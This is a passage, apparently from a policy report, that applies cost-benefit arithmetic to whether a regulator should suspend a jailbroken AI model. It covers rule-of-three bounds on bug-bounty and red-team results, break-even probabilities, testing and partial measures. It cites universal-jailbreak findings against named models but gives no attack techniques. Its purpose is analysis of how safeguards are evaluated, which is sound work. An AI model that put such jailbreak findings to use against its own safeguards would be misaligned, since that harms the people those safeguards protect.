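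A regulator can make its procedure public while keeping some of the detailed rules secret. The NRC withholds its detailed grading rules for cyber security and for mock attacks on plants, but they are appendices to the same manual, whose steps and colour-coded severity ratings are public.

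## Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of waiting

In 2001 the NRC had no settled rule for how strong a suspicion had to be before it closed a plant. One way to make such a rule is to compare the cost of a suspension with the harm it would probably prevent. The costs, harms and probabilities in the worked examples below are made up, and the units are arbitrary. The examples illustrate the method but can't show what anyone should have done about Fable 5.

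### What a clean test proves

Developers usually cite their tests as evidence that a serious weakness is unlikely. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

Medical researchers interpret results like this with the rule of three. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is a 95 percent upper bound, meaning that at any higher rate, at least one case would have turned up more than 95 percent of the time. For the bug bounty, the bound is about 3 finds per 1,000 hours, because at that rate the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours is

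(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05.

If a thousand outsiders then spent 100 hours each on Fable 5, they could find up to about 300 jailbreaks, though many might be duplicates.

That is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule can make side effects nobody saw in trials look more common than they are. But even at a rate far below the bound, such as 1 find per 100,000 hours, those outsiders would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak. Testers would need 300,000 hours without a find to lower the bound to that rate.

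The projection also assumes that the rate stays constant, that the outsiders are as skilled as the testers, and that Anthropic patches nothing. Patching would lower the number of finds, and better methods would raise it. Equal skill is probably the least realistic assumption. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who see no adverse events to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered, and for how long.

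It is also unclear what counts as one trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a tester who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic's defences withstood 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. That puts an upper bound on the rate of finding one at about 1 per 570 hours, or 1 per 66,000 attempts. The second figure sounds far more reassuring, although both come from the same tests.

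Two earlier tests show how little a test that finds no problems can rule out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours testing a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In a later public demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and found one. The set-ups differed, but by the rule of three, the first result was consistent with a rate of nearly four universal jailbreaks in 3,700 hours.

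A prompt that fails once may still work one time in 500, so testers can learn more by running it many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these small probabilities and used the largest to predict the worst result among many more prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method gives an estimate as well as a bound, but it assumes that later users will draw on the same kinds of prompts, and a determined attacker invents new ones.

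### The break-even probability

Suppose someone jailbreaks Larch's model Heron, and a full repair will take several weeks. Suspending Heron for that long costs Larch and its customers a total of 10 units. If Heron stays up, attackers do 200 units of harm if the weakness is serious and none if it isn't.

Suspending Heron costs 10 whether or not the weakness is serious. Leaving it up has an expected cost of 200 multiplied by the probability that the weakness is serious. The two are equal when that probability is 10/200, or 5 percent. At 4 percent, leaving Heron up has an expected cost of 8, so it is slightly better than suspending.

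At 6 percent the expected harm is 12, so the ministry should suspend Heron, even though the weakness will turn out to be harmless 94 times in 100. A suspension that proves unnecessary is therefore not evidence of a bad decision.

Kaur gives a similar rule in terms of odds. If the weakness is serious, leaving Heron up costs 190 more than suspending it. If it isn't, suspending Heron costs 10 more than leaving it up. The first mistake costs 19 times as much as the second, so the ministry should suspend Heron once the odds of a serious weakness pass 1 to 19, which is again a probability of 5 percent.

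The harm figure should include only the harm that a suspension would prevent. If attackers could do three quarters of the damage with a free model, suspending Heron would prevent harm of only 50, and the break-even probability would rise to 20 percent. Katie Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, claimed that restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did "nothing to impede attackers". If she was right, no probability, however high, could have justified the restrictions.

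The cost figure is just as easy to get wrong. The open letter against the controls, which had nearly 150 signatories when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), said the controls took the best models from defenders. Defense One quotes the letter as saying they had also "created market uncertainty". If such effects doubled the cost of suspending Heron to 20, the break-even probability would be 10 percent.

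### Testing before deciding

The ministry could also find out whether the weakness is serious. Suppose a decisive test costs 1 and takes a tenth of the period. If costs and harm are spread evenly over time, a tenth of the suspension costs 1 and a tenth of the harm is 20. If the test shows a serious weakness, the ministry suspends Heron for the remaining nine tenths, at a cost of 9. At a probability of 4 percent, the expected costs are:

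| | Heron up during the test | Heron down during the test |
|---|---|---|
| The test | 1 | 1 |
| While it runs | 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 | 1 |
| Suspension afterwards, if serious | 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 | 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 |
| Total | about 2.2 | about 2.4 |

Either way, testing is much cheaper than leaving Heron up for the whole period (8) or suspending it without a test (10).

The order of the two columns reverses at 5 percent because each day of the test is a smaller version of the original choice. If a suspension that starts after the test still costs the full 10, for instance because customers leave anyway, the order reverses at about 4.8 percent.

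On these figures, testing is cheaper than leaving Heron up without a test if the probability is above about 0.6 percent, and cheaper than suspending it without a test if the probability is below about 89 percent. Even if Larch put the probability at 2 percent and the ministry put it at 40 percent, both should still want the test.

Real tests are rarely decisive. Suppose this one gives an alarming result for 90 percent of serious weaknesses and 10 percent of harmless ones. A clean result then lowers the probability of a serious weakness from 4 percent to about 0.5 percent, and an alarming one raises it to about 27 percent. If the ministry keeps Heron running during the test and suspends it after an alarming result, the expected cost rises from 2.2 to about 3.7, which is still less than half the cost of doing nothing.

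A long list of harmful prompts is usually a poor test. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator would need 92,097 prompts without a failure to distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts from one that fails once in 20,000. Three independent clean runs of a test as accurate as the one just described would be enough.

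Kaur adds that testers should first try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. They could have used Mythos 5 for this in the test Mowshowitz proposed for Fable 5. If testers could not find the hard flaws with Mythos 5, failing to find them with a jailbroken Fable 5 would not show that Fable 5 lacked the ability.

### Changing the harm figure

The figure of 200 is a guess. The table shows the effect of changing it, keeping the probability at 4 percent and assuming the test is decisive.

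| Harm if serious | Break-even probability | Leave up | Suspend | Test while up | Test while down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.8 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 20% | 2.0 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 5% | 8.0 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 40.0 | 10 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

If the harm is only 20, the test isn't worth its cost. At 1,000, the ministry should take Heron down immediately, before testing it. Testing with Heron down costs the same in every row because attackers can't use Heron during the test, so this is the safest choice for an official who has little idea how large the harm could be.

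The calculation also depends on when the harm happens. If the jailbreak is already public, attackers may rush to use it before Larch repairs it. Suppose 120 of the 200 falls within the first tenth of the period. Testing with Heron up then costs about 6.2, compared with 2.4 with Heron down. If only the researchers who found the jailbreak know about it, most of the harm would come later, and the case for leaving Heron up during the test is stronger.

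### Unknown probabilities and precaution

The 4 percent figure is an estimate. Two competent analysts could reasonably put it at 1 percent and 20 percent, which fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

An official who won't estimate how likely the weakness is to be serious can still compare outcomes. If it is serious, suspending at once costs 10, testing with Heron down costs 11, testing with it up costs 30, and leaving it up costs 200. If it is harmless, suspending costs 10, testing with Heron down costs 2, testing with it up costs 1, and leaving it up costs nothing. Testing with Heron down therefore costs at most 2 more than the best choice in hindsight. This is a good argument for a short pause if the test is quick and officials lift the suspension after a clean result. Without a test or an end date, a pause can easily turn into the full suspension.

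The method is weakest when the possible harm is catastrophic. If a jailbreak could do harm valued at 1,000,000, the break-even probability is 1 in 100,000. No one can distinguish that from 1 in a million by judgment, and tests may not help either. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 trials without a failure are only weak evidence about failures rarer than about 1 in 70,000. If no one can estimate the probability, whoever supplies the largest harm figure would win every argument, and the ministry would have to suspend every capable model.

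Supporters of the precautionary principle would rely less on such arithmetic. They hold that when harm could be grave or irreversible, regulators should act before they have proof. Their best argument is that the ministry can lift a suspension next week, but nobody can take back a list of flaws once an attacker has copied it. The older approach to medical devices that the FDA mentions, in which the manufacturer assumes an attack is certain, follows similar reasoning.

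Critics reply that precautions can also do serious harm, as Moussouris says of the 2013 controls on intrusion software. If the utilities lose Heron for a month and miss a flaw that an attacker then uses, the town still loses its water. A rule against any action with a small chance of disaster would forbid the ministry from either suspending Heron or leaving it available.

The critics are right that long suspensions can do lasting damage of their own. A short pause is easier to defend as a precaution, because the ministry can lift it before most of that damage happens.

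### Who pays, and who gets the blame

Adding up all the costs hides who bears them. Suppose the suspension would cost Larch 6 and its customers 4, and Larch would pay for only 20 of the 200 in harm. If Larch considered only its own money, it would want to keep Heron running until the probability of harm reached 30 percent. A resident who doesn't use Heron but depends on the water supply would want it suspended at almost any probability. Larch and the resident could both accept the ministry's estimate of the danger and still disagree about whether to suspend Heron.

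Officials have their own interests too. If they leave Heron up and an attack follows, people will blame them. If they suspend it needlessly, much of the harm goes unseen, because nobody hears about the flaws that utilities would have found with it. An official who gives the harm from suspension only a fifth of its full weight will suspend Heron at a 1 percent risk instead of 5 percent.

This doesn't always make regulators too strict. At Davis-Besse, the cost of closing early was obvious while the danger was still hidden, and the NRC waited. Officials seem likely to avoid whichever mistake is easier to see. If they wrote down the estimated costs and probability before deciding, others could at least check for this bias afterwards.

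### Partial measures

The 5 percent break-even point assumes that the only choices are to suspend Heron or leave it alone. CNAS lists several steps in between, from patching a single jailbreak to limiting access to users with verified identities, and recommends matching the step to the risk. The next table gives made-up figures for such steps, again assuming a harm of 200 if the weakness is serious. The last four columns show the expected total cost at different probabilities that it is serious.

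| Measure | Cost | Harm that remains | 1% | 4% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 |
| Closer monitoring | 0.5 | 60% | 1.7 | 5.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 |
| Patch deadline | 1 | 45% | 1.9 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 46.0 |
| Restricted access | 4 | 10% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Full suspension | 10 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Monitoring is cheapest at 1 percent, a patch deadline at 4 percent and restricted access at 20 percent. Full suspension is cheapest only above 30 percent, six times the original threshold. So an official who wants to suspend a model should have to explain why milder measures would not work.

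Monitoring, patch deadlines and restricted access may not always be enough. Monitoring does little against an attacker who needs only one answer, because Larch may not close the account until the damage is done. A patch deadline leaves the weakness open until the patch arrives, and the patch may block only the reported technique, as Tom's Hardware noted of the Fable 5 patch. Restricted access works only if the developer can already tell its customers apart, and Anthropic could not do so by nationality on 12 June.

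Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Its example of a jailbreak in the most severe category is one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. In Heron's terms, much of the 200 would already be gone. A ministry would probably want some mitigation to start while the developer was still confirming the severity.

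The figures for remaining harm also need checking, because a developer that wants to avoid a suspension has an incentive to exaggerate how well a milder measure will work. The NRC learned only after its decision on Davis-Besse that one of FirstEnergy's interim measures was weaker than the agency had thought. The ministry should itself try to bypass Larch's patch before accepting the patch in place of a suspension.
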